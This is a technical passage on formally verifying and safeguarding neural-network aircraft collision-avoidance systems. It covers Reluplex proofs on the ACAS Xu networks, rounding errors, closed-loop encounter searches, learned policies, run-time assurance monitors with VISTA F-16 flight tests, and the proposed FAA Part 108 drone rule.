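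### An example with two units

A network from the Reluplex paper has one input x, two units and one output y:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

Its output is the absolute value of x. Suppose that someone claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex searches for a violation, so it adds the condition y ≥ 0.5 and starts with every variable at zero:

1. y is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
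2. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so raise f₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit's output is 0.5 but its total b₁ is 0, so raise b₁ to 0.5.
4. Since b₁ must equal x, set x to 0.5.
5. Since b₂ must equal −x, set b₂ to −0.5. The second unit's output should then be 0, which it already is.

Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the claim is false. The search never had to choose a case.

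Reluplex may have to split a problem into cases to prove a true claim. Suppose the claim is that y stays below 1.1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is at most 1, but this only shows that y is at most 2. Reluplex therefore considers separately the cases where the first unit is active and inactive. If it is active, x is at least 0, b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and f₁ is 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y stays below 1.1 in both cases, the claim holds for every x in the range. One split is enough here because fixing the first unit's state also fixes the second's.

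### What Reluplex proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested each of their ten properties on the networks to which it was meant to apply.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved |
| 2 | Clear of conflict not the worst advisory in the same situation | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
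| 3 | A turn if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | A turn if the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Strong right if a near intruder approaches from the left | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved |
| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | unresolved |
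| 8 | Clear of conflict or weak left if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Strong left for a nearby intruder even if the last advisory was weak right | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Clear of conflict for a far-away intruder | 1 | proved |

In total, Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. This was a large advance, since earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex also solved all eight queries in a simpler set, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within four hours. It was still slow, taking 50 hours to check Property 6 on a single network.

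Property 2 turned out to be wrong. Katz, Barrett and colleagues decided that its 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory and may keep a turn going when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, however, was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues have since found that property 8 holds for the table, which supports the view that the compression introduced the error.

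Boniol and colleagues also report that four of the ten properties fail on at least some of the tables, and ask whether the table or the property should count as correct. Their evidence that the tables and properties conflict is weaker than it first appears. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that the original definitions exclude. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the representation the researchers checked stores only the chosen advisory, so they must have tested slightly different properties.

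Reluplex can also check whether a small change in the input changes the advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried this at five arbitrary input points for one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any input variable altered the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. This sensitivity matters because sensors make errors, but checking five points gives no assurance about the rest of the input space.

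### The same networks in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the field's annual competition in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 queries that cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each.

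Some queries remain hard for some tools. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a program to choose which unit to split on next. With a one-hour limit per query, the program left 23 of 170 ACAS Xu queries unresolved, compared with 27 for an existing rule of thumb. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) studies the same networks but calculates bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property, which suits a risk assessment better than a yes-or-no answer.

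Progress on this benchmark mainly means getting better at solving a fixed set of mathematical problems. The competition applies property 3 to three networks that the original study left out, in which the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation and "clear of conflict" is a reasonable advisory. The 2026 probability study describes property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, although the original property only requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst advisory. These differences matter little for comparing solvers, but a certifier would need to know that each proved statement is one that pilots and regulators want.

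### When rounding defeats a proof

The Reluplex method is defined for real numbers, but both the solver and the network run on computers that round. Exact arithmetic would have made the solver at least ten times slower, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues used floating-point numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, the basic steps of the simplex method, their program measured the accumulated rounding error and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee their correctness.

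Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the problem is practical. They gave a method for finding inputs that contradict a verifier's claim that a network is robust. They also constructed networks whose weights cause another type of verifier to give wrong answers.

For example, suppose a unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next layer subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the sum is rounded to 100,000,000 and the output is 0. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would be correct for the mathematical function but not for the program. Trained networks seldom have such extreme weights, but a much smaller error can change an advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

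One remedy is for the solver to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, does this. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested it on 180 ACAS Xu queries and attributed an anomaly in one to suspected numerical instability. A proof checker can catch the solver's mistakes, but it doesn't account for how the network rounds numbers on the aircraft. A complete argument would have to cover the exact order of operations on the aircraft's processor.

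### From one decision to a whole encounter

Property 3 concerns two aircraft at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways only about 22 ft in that time. The proof therefore shows that the network reacts, but the reaction comes far too late to prevent an NMAC. Avoiding one depends on the advisories in the preceding minute, on how the aircraft respond to them, and on whether later advisories support or undo earlier ones.

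Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision-avoidance system should at least be safe under these favourable conditions.

Their method works backwards from the NMAC:

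1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs.
2. Divide all possible NMAC states into small groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible advisory.
4. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the ones where they really give that advisory.
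5. Repeat until no earlier states remain, in which case the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, the distance at which the system becomes active.
6. If a path leads all the way back, replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If that replay is safe, make the grid finer and try again.

The search usually found real NMACs with the original networks in less than a minute. In one, the intruder was so much faster than the ownship that even a turn at maximum range came too late. A longer range might solve that. In a more worrying case, an induced NMAC, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path, but the networks commanded a turn that brought the ownship back in front of it.

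A third case, which lasted 159 seconds, pointed to a flaw in how the networks receive their inputs. A few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point θ jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Checking the ten Reluplex properties would not have revealed the problem, since each property concerns a single moment.

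Bak and Tran then proved safety for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found another NMAC. The proved range covers few unmanned aircraft because it starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise. The proof also applies only to the networks with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran checked for an NMAC only once per second. Two aircraft at these speeds can close by as much as 2,400 ft between checks, while the NMAC zone is only 1,000 ft across.

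The paper's title attributes the NMACs to compression, but the evidence does not show whether the networks or the policy they copy caused them. Bak and Tran report no runs of the original table on the same encounters, so some of these NMACs might occur with the table too, especially the one where the intruder is too fast. The induced NMAC and the case with the jump in θ would be the most useful to replay with the table.

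Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters with speeds and directions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. A batch contained about 17 NMACs on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In 150 million runs with converging altitudes, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search had found one at 964 ft/s. These counts don't measure the risk in service, because speeds in real traffic are not evenly distributed.

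Earlier closed-loop studies, which Bak and Tran summarize, worked forwards from a set of starting states and calculated all the states that could follow. One of them proved safety for a simplified system, Horizontal CAS, with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. Its method could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a slow pilot, which the backward method does not, but it took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds but with the larger networks, Bak and Tran needed about a minute on a 128-processor machine, or roughly two hours of processor time. Forward studies of the full set of 45 networks have covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

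### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

A designer who can't prove a network safe everywhere can limit its use to states where it has been shown to match the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid of network and table that works this way. In slides on the same line of work, Pagetti (2023) describes the retained part of the table as a "safety net" for states where the networks do not replicate it well.

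Before flight, the designer divides the inputs into small boxes and uses a verifier to search each one for a disagreement between the network and the table. If the verifier proves there is none, the network may handle that box. If it finds a disagreement or runs out of time, the designer keeps the table's entries for that box. In flight, a short piece of ordinary code determines which box the aircraft are in and calls the network or the table accordingly.

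The table gives a certifier an independent statement of the right answer, which a learned controller usually lacks. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation for certifying machine learning, because the network replaces a table that serves as the "golden truth". The network must give the same advisory as the table, a requirement that a developer can write down, trace and test. If a verifier fails to finish, the only penalty is higher memory use. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* organizes such evidence into structured arguments intended to fit the draft standard for machine learning in aviation.

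The hybrid also avoids the weakness in the 2016 argument for inherited trust, which did not cover paths created by switching between values of D. If the hybrid gives the table's advisory in every state, the aircraft follows the same path it would with the table. Every simulation, search and flight test of the table then still applies, and the hybrid also has any faults the table has.

Exact agreement between the network and the table is hard to achieve because a table read at the nearest grid point changes its advisory at the edges of grid cells, and a network's boundary between two advisories will rarely follow those edges. The designer must either keep the table for all the cells along each boundary or accept a looser standard, such as any advisory that the table gives at a neighbouring grid point. The looser standard saves memory, but it allows sequences of advisories that the table would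 never issue, so the closed-loop behaviour must be checked again.

ACAS X also uses the scores in its table, not just the best advisory for each state. It averages these scores over the states the aircraft might be in, so replacing the table with a network can change its choice even when the two agree on the best advisory in each state. In this invented example, states A and B are equally likely and lower scores are better.

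| | Cost of turning | Cost of no manoeuvre | Best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, state A | 10 | 12 | Turn |
| Table, state B | 8 | 2 | No manoeuvre |
| Table, average | 9 | 7 | No manoeuvre |
| Network, state A | 9 | 20 | Turn |
| Network, state B | 12 | 2 | No manoeuvre |
| Network, average | 10.5 | 11 | Turn |

The network's errors all lie in the direction that the asymmetric loss treats as harmless. To rule out such cases, the verifier would have to bound the score errors as well as compare the advisories.

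The safety net needs much more memory than the networks themselves. Boniol and colleagues put the five current tables at 944 MB each and the networks at about 0.5 MB per table. They estimate that adding the safety net raises the networks' figure to at least 65 MB per table, based on a study that held one of the table's variables fixed. Five tables would then need at least 325 MB, above the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues aimed for.

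Boniol and colleagues propose storing the policy in binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. They write each grid state as a string of bits, and a diagram tests one bit at a time and merges all the branches that end in the same way. Neighbouring states usually share an advisory, so many branches merge. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB in total, and the researchers checked the resulting code against every entry in the tables. On four small embedded computers, a look-up took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for a network.

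The diagrams match the table exactly at its grid points, so they need neither a network verifier nor a safety net. But they store only the best advisory in each state and leave out the advisories' scores. ACAS Xu needs those scores to combine the costs of several intruders, average over uncertain states and apply its online costs. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

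## Learned policies behind a run-time monitor

Engineers can check the ACAS Xu networks against the table that the networks copy. A policy learned by deep reinforcement learning has no such table, because a neural network learns it directly from simulated encounters. Perotto argues for trying this approach in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, because the current ACAS Xu table is huge, forces continuous measurements onto an artificial grid, and covers only one other aircraft at a time. Learning could avoid these drawbacks, but the developer then needs another way to show that the policy is safe. The usual proposal is a run-time monitor, a simple checked component that overrides the network when a safety condition is about to fail.

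### Learning from sampled experience

Dynamic programming on a grid performs a backup at every grid point and averages over every possible next state. Reinforcement learning uses samples instead. A simulator starts an encounter, the current policy picks an advisory a in state s, and the simulator draws one next state s′ and a reward r. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from choosing a now and the best advisories afterwards. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

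( r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where γ is the discount factor and Q̄ is an older copy of the network, which the training program replaces only occasionally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's estimate for "no advisory" is −0.20, the reward for the step is zero, and the best advisory in the next state has a value of −0.50. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.495, so training moves the estimate down towards it. The DQN averages over next states through many such sampled updates, whereas a full backup would average over all of them at once.

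This method needs no grid, and it concentrates on states that a reasonable policy would reach. But each change to the weights alters the values of many states, including the values used as targets. The same feedback made Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example diverge. The older copy of the network and training on random batches of stored experience both weaken this feedback, but neither guarantees convergence in general.

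Other methods train a network to output the probability of each action directly. After a batch of simulated flights, the program raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. *Towards safe deep reinforcement learning for autonomous airborne collision avoidance systems* uses one such method, Proximal Policy Optimization, to fly a vehicle to a waypoint through uncooperative traffic in a simple two-dimensional airspace. It combines a reward at the end of each flight with small rewards at every step, because a final reward alone gives little information about which turn mattered.

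### A network against the table it would replace

In *UAV Collision Avoidance Policy Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfe (2017) trained DQNs on the ACAS Xu problem, with the usual seven state variables and five turn advisories. He wanted a faster way to try different penalties, because each table took about 60 hours to compute on a 16-core machine. His final network had eight hidden layers of 256 or 512 units, and most networks trained for about 30 hours on one GPU. He gave the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, which avoids the jump at 180 degrees that Bak and Tran suspect caused one of their NMACs.

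He tested the policies on 10,000 encounters from a model fitted to real flights. The table below shows some of the results. Dropout switches off a small random share of the network's units during training, which makes the policy smoother. Double DQN changes the training target to counter a tendency to overestimate values.

| Policy | NMACs per million encounters | Alert | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
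| Table from dynamic programming | 19 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| DQN trained on the table's grid | 17 | 54.6% | 1.1% |
| DQN without dropout | 195 | 55.3% | 0.3% |
| DQN with 1% dropout | 28 | 48.8% | 0.03% |
| DQN in the comparison with Double DQN | 194 | 46.5% | 1.3% |
| Double DQN | 36 | 56.8% | 0.1% |

The difference between 17 and 19 is too small to support Wulfe's conclusion that a DQN can outperform dynamic programming. A single NMAC in 10,000 equally weighted encounters would give a rate of 100 per million, so the encounters must have been weighted unequally. Of the ten networks he reports, six have rates between 17 and 36 and four have rates between 191 and 197. One heavily weighted encounter, or a few that tend to fail together, could produce this gap. Wulfe warns that his results may be overfitted to a relatively small set of encounters.

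Wulfe trained the best network on transitions between grid points because the penalties had been tuned for a grid, but this also gave up the method's main advantage. Some standard techniques for stabilizing training failed too. For instance, limiting the size of each weight update kept the network from learning when to reverse an advisory, because reversals are rare and their large penalty then had too little effect.

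Wulfe kept those penalties fixed in these comparisons. Cone, Owen and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory (2022) instead worked on the penalties in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*.

### Are learned policies brittle?

Katz and colleagues describe such techniques as "often brittle" and say they need careful tuning to make the logic safe. Their example of deep reinforcement learning is the Lincoln Laboratory study, which is about tuning penalties. Wulfe's results fit the claim, since adding 1% dropout cut the NMAC rate from 195 to 28 per million, though his small test set may exaggerate such differences.

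Learned policies and ACAS X both need careful tuning, and ACAS X went through nine rounds of it. The effect of each change is harder to identify in a learned policy. Dynamic programming gives the same table every time for the same grid, probabilities and costs, so the ACAS X engineers could attribute a change in behaviour to the cost they had altered. Training a network uses random starting weights and samples, so two runs with identical settings can produce different policies. A developer who changes a penalty therefore has to repeat the training to tell whether the penalty or chance changed the behaviour.

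This difficulty arises during training. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function that engineers can test with the same simulations and searches they would use for a table. They could train twenty networks and keep the best, if they use fresh encounters for the final test. The evidence for brittleness is also thin. Katz and colleagues cite a single study of deep reinforcement learning, and Wulfe tested all his networks on the same 10,000 encounters.

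More recent results are better, but they concern separation, the layer before collision avoidance. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trained policies for fleets of small drones whose routes merge and cross. When the two fleets were of different types, the learned policies had 71.4% fewer NMACs than rule-based ones and completed 5.5% more missions. For fleets of the same type, the figures were 43.3% and 1.9%. Mission success was slightly higher still when one fleet learned and the other kept its rules. The study compared learning with hand-written rules instead of an optimized table. Its average improvements also do not show how brittle the policies are, since measuring that would require repeated training from different random starts.

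In *Plan-and-Avoid*, Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026) chose rules over a learned policy to generate advisories that clear traffic from the path of an aircraft making an emergency landing. They argue that a learned policy would need training across many geometries and aircraft types and would be difficult to certify. Their rules found a feasible advisory in all 575 simulated conflicts, with a worst-case response time of 5.7 seconds. They did not test a learned policy, so these results show only that rules were adequate for their problem.

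### When the monitor must take over

A run-time monitor sits between a complex controller, such as a learned policy, and the aircraft, and has a simple backup manoeuvre that engineers can analyse fully. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets already works this way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. If the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies learning to this task for the Hurjet, a jet trainer. A learned policy that flew the recovery itself would be the component that most needed assurance.

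The monitor has to act while the backup still works, which is well before an accident. Let C be the set of acceptable states, for example those without an NMAC. Let C_b be a smaller set inside C that the aircraft never leaves while it flies the backup, and let φ_b(t, x) be the state t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. The set S of recoverable states contains every x for which

φ_b(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ_b(T, x) is in C_b.

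The monitor lets the complex controller take action a for the next step only if

F(x, a, w) is in S for every allowed disturbance w

and nothing leaves C during the step. F gives the next state, and w includes anything the intruder may do. Otherwise the backup flies the aircraft. If a flight starts in S, it stays there: each permitted action leads to another state in S, and whenever the monitor refuses one, the backup is still safe from the present state. The argument makes no assumption about how the complex controller chooses its actions.

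For a one-dimensional example, take a drone flying straight towards a fixed barrier. Its speed is v, its distance from the barrier is d, and its backup is to brake at b = 5 m/s² until it hovers. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v² ÷ (2b), so a state is recoverable if

d − v² ÷ (2b) ≥ 0.

The monitor decides every half second. The drone starts 60 m from the barrier at 20 m/s. Its learned controller first proposes accelerating at 4 m/s², then holding speed.

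| Present distance and speed | Proposed action | Distance left after the step | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 20 m/s | Accelerate | 49.5 m | 48.4 m | Allow |
| 49.5 m, 22 m/s | Hold speed | 38.5 m | 48.4 m | Brake |

The drone stops about 1 m short of the barrier. If the monitor had checked only the present state, it would have allowed the second action, because the remaining 49.5 m exceeds the 48.4 m stopping distance. Braking half a second later, the drone would have hit the barrier at about 10 m/s. The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. If the drone can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 22 m/s takes 60.5 m, and it hits the barrier even though the monitor worked as designed.

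### The standard for run-time assurance

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out this architecture for aviation. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires from software developers. The standard applies run-time assurance to functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, a category that includes commercial off-the-shelf products and learned policies.

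The assurance effort moves to the monitor and its supporting components, which according to ASTM must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. That level would be demanding if a faulty monitor could allow a mid-air collision. The standard also covers how to determine the safe boundaries and how completely the monitor covers the hazards, but each developer must work out the recoverable states for a particular aircraft.

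The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems generally, and ASTM's 2026 collection of standards still lists it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include an FAA employee and a Boeing engineer, explain the reasons for the revision.

### Control barrier functions

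A monitor that switches abruptly between controllers can disturb the flight. A control barrier function makes the transition gradual. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In its usual form, the method permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The aircraft may approach the edge quickly when it is far away but must slow its approach as h shrinks. In the braking example, h is d − v² ÷ (2b), and the condition limits the drone's acceleration to b · (αh ÷ v − 1). With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are as follows.

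| Distance to the barrier | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one. This takes a lot of computation for a realistic aircraft model, because the filter must calculate how a change in each state variable would alter the whole backup path.

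Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid that calculation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Here β is a positive constant, and h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, including the margin for ending inside C_b. λ rises from near 0 far from the edge, where the pilot has nearly full control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. With β = 0.05 per metre, a drone 60 m from the barrier has λ = 0.37, so a request to hold speed becomes braking at about 1.8 m/s². Singletary and colleagues state a theorem that the blended command keeps the aircraft in S if the model is exact and the functions involved are sufficiently smooth.

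### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested this filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight-control experiments. The aircraft flew five times from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and covered 14 test points. A human pilot flew it with instructions to try to break the limits. The team believes this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

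The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a straight boundary. The filter predicted this turn with an eight-variable model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed.

| What the filter guarded | Limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) | 0.2 to 4 g | Brief overshoots by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 ft | No violation, but some bouncing near the limits |
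| Geofence | A straight boundary | No crossing, despite aggressive rolls towards it |
| All three kinds of limit | Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Geofence and floor held for 10 minutes of repeated attempts, with slight load-factor overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, although the measured load factor exceeded its limits. They tried to enforce these limits by capping the command instead of computing a set of recoverable states, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way their model did not predict. They suggest adding a margin or using a better actuator model. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the filter did not guard against.

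In the altitude test, when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, control shifted rapidly between pilot and backup, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. A stronger backup response would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot with less control. The filter also began to act fairly far from the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues describe as conservative.

These tests are good evidence that this kind of filter can run on a fast aircraft and withstand a pilot who tries to defeat it. They did not involve a learned policy or another aircraft. The safety argument for the filter does not depend on who gives the commands, so replacing the pilot with a network should matter less than adding an intruder. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding nearby aircraft to future work; it would need an evasive manoeuvre as the backup.

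### Why an intruder is harder than a fence

A drone that can hover is safe once it stops short of a fence. In earlier tests, the same method stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a fence. But hovering does not protect a drone from another aircraft, which could still fly into it, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover.

The monitor's condition must hold for every maneuver the intruder is allowed to make, and in some cases this means that no state is recoverable. Suppose two aircraft meet head-on at the same altitude and the ownship's backup is to climb at 1,500 ft/min. A few seconds' warning is enough if the intruder flies level, but if the intruder may climb just as fast, the backup cannot guarantee any vertical separation, however early it begins. In the 2016 experiment the intruder was twice as fast as the ownship, and an intruder that could turn freely at that speed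 would eventually catch the ownship from any starting position.

The designer therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder does, such as a maximum turn rate, or accept a small probability of failure. Coordination messages help if the intruder has a compatible system and obeys them. Even then, the guarantee covers only flights that begin in S. If the sensors first detect a small drone at close range, the encounter may already be outside S, and the designer must decide separately what the aircraft should do.

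A monitor that uses the same sensors as the learned policy is subject to the same sensor errors. If the radar misses an intruder, neither the policy nor the monitor will respond to it. The monitor can add a margin for errors of known size, but catching a missed detection requires an independent sensor.

### What a cautious monitor gives away

Every margin makes the monitor intervene earlier, and so does a weak backup. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 m/s straight towards a geofence. A level turn at a 60-degree bank has a radius of 2.4 km, compared with 1.1 km at 75 degrees. A monitor whose backup uses the gentler turn must take over about 1.3 km, or 6 seconds, before the sharper turn becomes necessary, even if the learned policy could have made the sharper turn safely.

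One of the main advantages of an optimized collision avoidance policy is that it can wait before manoeuvring. The ACAS X table often waits even half a minute before a possible collision. In the earlier head-on example, the ownship needed almost 30 seconds' warning for a climb to be provably safe if its pilot might first manoeuvre the wrong way for five seconds. A monitor that allowed for this error would start the climb while the table would still wait. An automatic response removes the pilot's delay, but allowing for the intruder's manoeuvres can require a similar margin.

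The developer should therefore measure the risk ratio and the number of deviations with the monitor in place, and preferably train the policy with it too. Otherwise the policy may learn to wait for opportunities that the monitor will never allow. The monitor also does not prevent excessive alerts, so a network that alerts in nearly every encounter could satisfy the safety condition on every flight and still be useless in practice.

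The 2016 method instead limits the optimizer to tuning inside a trusted rule. Every heading comes from the rule, so even faulty weights can only select a different one of the rule's headings. But the rule does not check whether a safe escape will remain after the next step, and one badly timed change of D could cause an NMAC. A monitor makes that check before every step, and the learned policy can choose any action that passes. This freedom helps only if the set of recoverable states is large enough to give the policy a meaningful choice of actions.

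A designer could also combine the methods, with the optimizer choosing D, the rule proposing a heading, and a monitor rejecting any heading from which the backup could no longer work. In the earlier example, the ownship had turned right for ten seconds when an increase in D turned it back to the left. If the backup was to continue the right turn, the monitor could have rejected the reversal as soon as it put that escape at risk. It would still have allowed the same reversal earlier, when there was room to pass behind the intruder.

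## What regulators now require of unmanned aircraft and of machine learning

Before any of these controllers can fly routinely on an unmanned aircraft, a regulator has to accept both the aircraft's ability to avoid other aircraft and the evidence for its software. In December 2026, the requirements for avoidance were published equipment standards and an American operating rule still under review. For software containing machine learning, regulators had drafts, guidance and agreements with individual manufacturers.

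### Equipment standards and tests near an airport

RTCA's minimum operational performance standards for unmanned aircraft include DO-386 for ACAS Xu and DO-396 for ACAS sXu. DO-365, which includes DAIDALUS, covers detect-and-avoid systems.

On a drone, the sensors can limit the risk ratio more than the logic does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the NMACs a drone would have without any system involve aircraft that broadcast their position, and that its avoidance system prevents 90% of these. If the drone can't detect the other aircraft at all, its overall risk ratio is

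0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

Better logic that halves the remaining risk from broadcasting aircraft lowers the total risk ratio only to 0.24. Keeping the original logic but adding a sensor that detects half of the silent aircraft lowers it to 0.19. A drone's risk ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of broadcasting and silent aircraft used to calculate it.

Standards for these systems are still developing. In April 2026 the American company Reliable Robotics announced that it had finished a series of ACAS X flight tests for the FAA. According to the aviation news site AVweb, the company tested its detect-and-avoid system on simulators connected to real hardware and in scripted encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California. Virginia Tech's drone test centre took part, and the avionics makers Sagetech, Collins and uAvionix supported the work.

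Airports are difficult for such a system because aircraft in a traffic pattern routinely fly close together. Alert thresholds that suit cruising flight would produce many unnecessary alerts there, as TCAS did on the approaches to Boston. ACAS X therefore behaves differently near airports, and the company calls further validation of this change a key result, but the announcement includes no alert rates or miss distances. The company gave its data to the two RTCA committees that work on detect-and-avoid and collision avoidance, for use in future standards.

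### The proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

American operators who want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have depended on case-by-case FAA exemptions. On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published a proposed replacement, known as Part 108. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as performance-based regulations with requirements that include remote identification, detect-and-avoid capability and operator certification. "Performance-based" normally means that a regulation sets the required result and leaves the choice of equipment open. If that holds here, an operator could in principle use a table, a tuned rule or a neural network, provided the evidence satisfied the FAA.

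Congress required the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, which made the deadline 7 December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules for the White House, had been examining the final version since 10 July. The review was still open on 3 December. The FAA had issued the proposal eleven months late.

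### Who gives way to whom

The most disputed part of the proposal would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft in some circumstances. A drone would still have to yield to any crewed aircraft broadcasting its position through an ADS-B Out transmitter or another approved device. It would also have to yield in the controlled airspace around busier airports, to aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position would have to give way to the drone.

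The practical case for this arrangement is that a drone with a simple receiver can locate a broadcasting aircraft at long range, whereas detecting a silent one takes a camera, radar or microphone that may be too heavy for a small airframe or too unreliable. But the pilot of the crewed aircraft then has to see the drone. From 500 m away, a drone one metre across looks as wide as a 2 mm bead seen from one metre. If the drone flies at 30 m/s towards a light aircraft approaching at 100 knots, the two will cover those 500 m in about six seconds. TCAS, by comparison, gives an airliner's crew at least 20 seconds to look for a much larger target.

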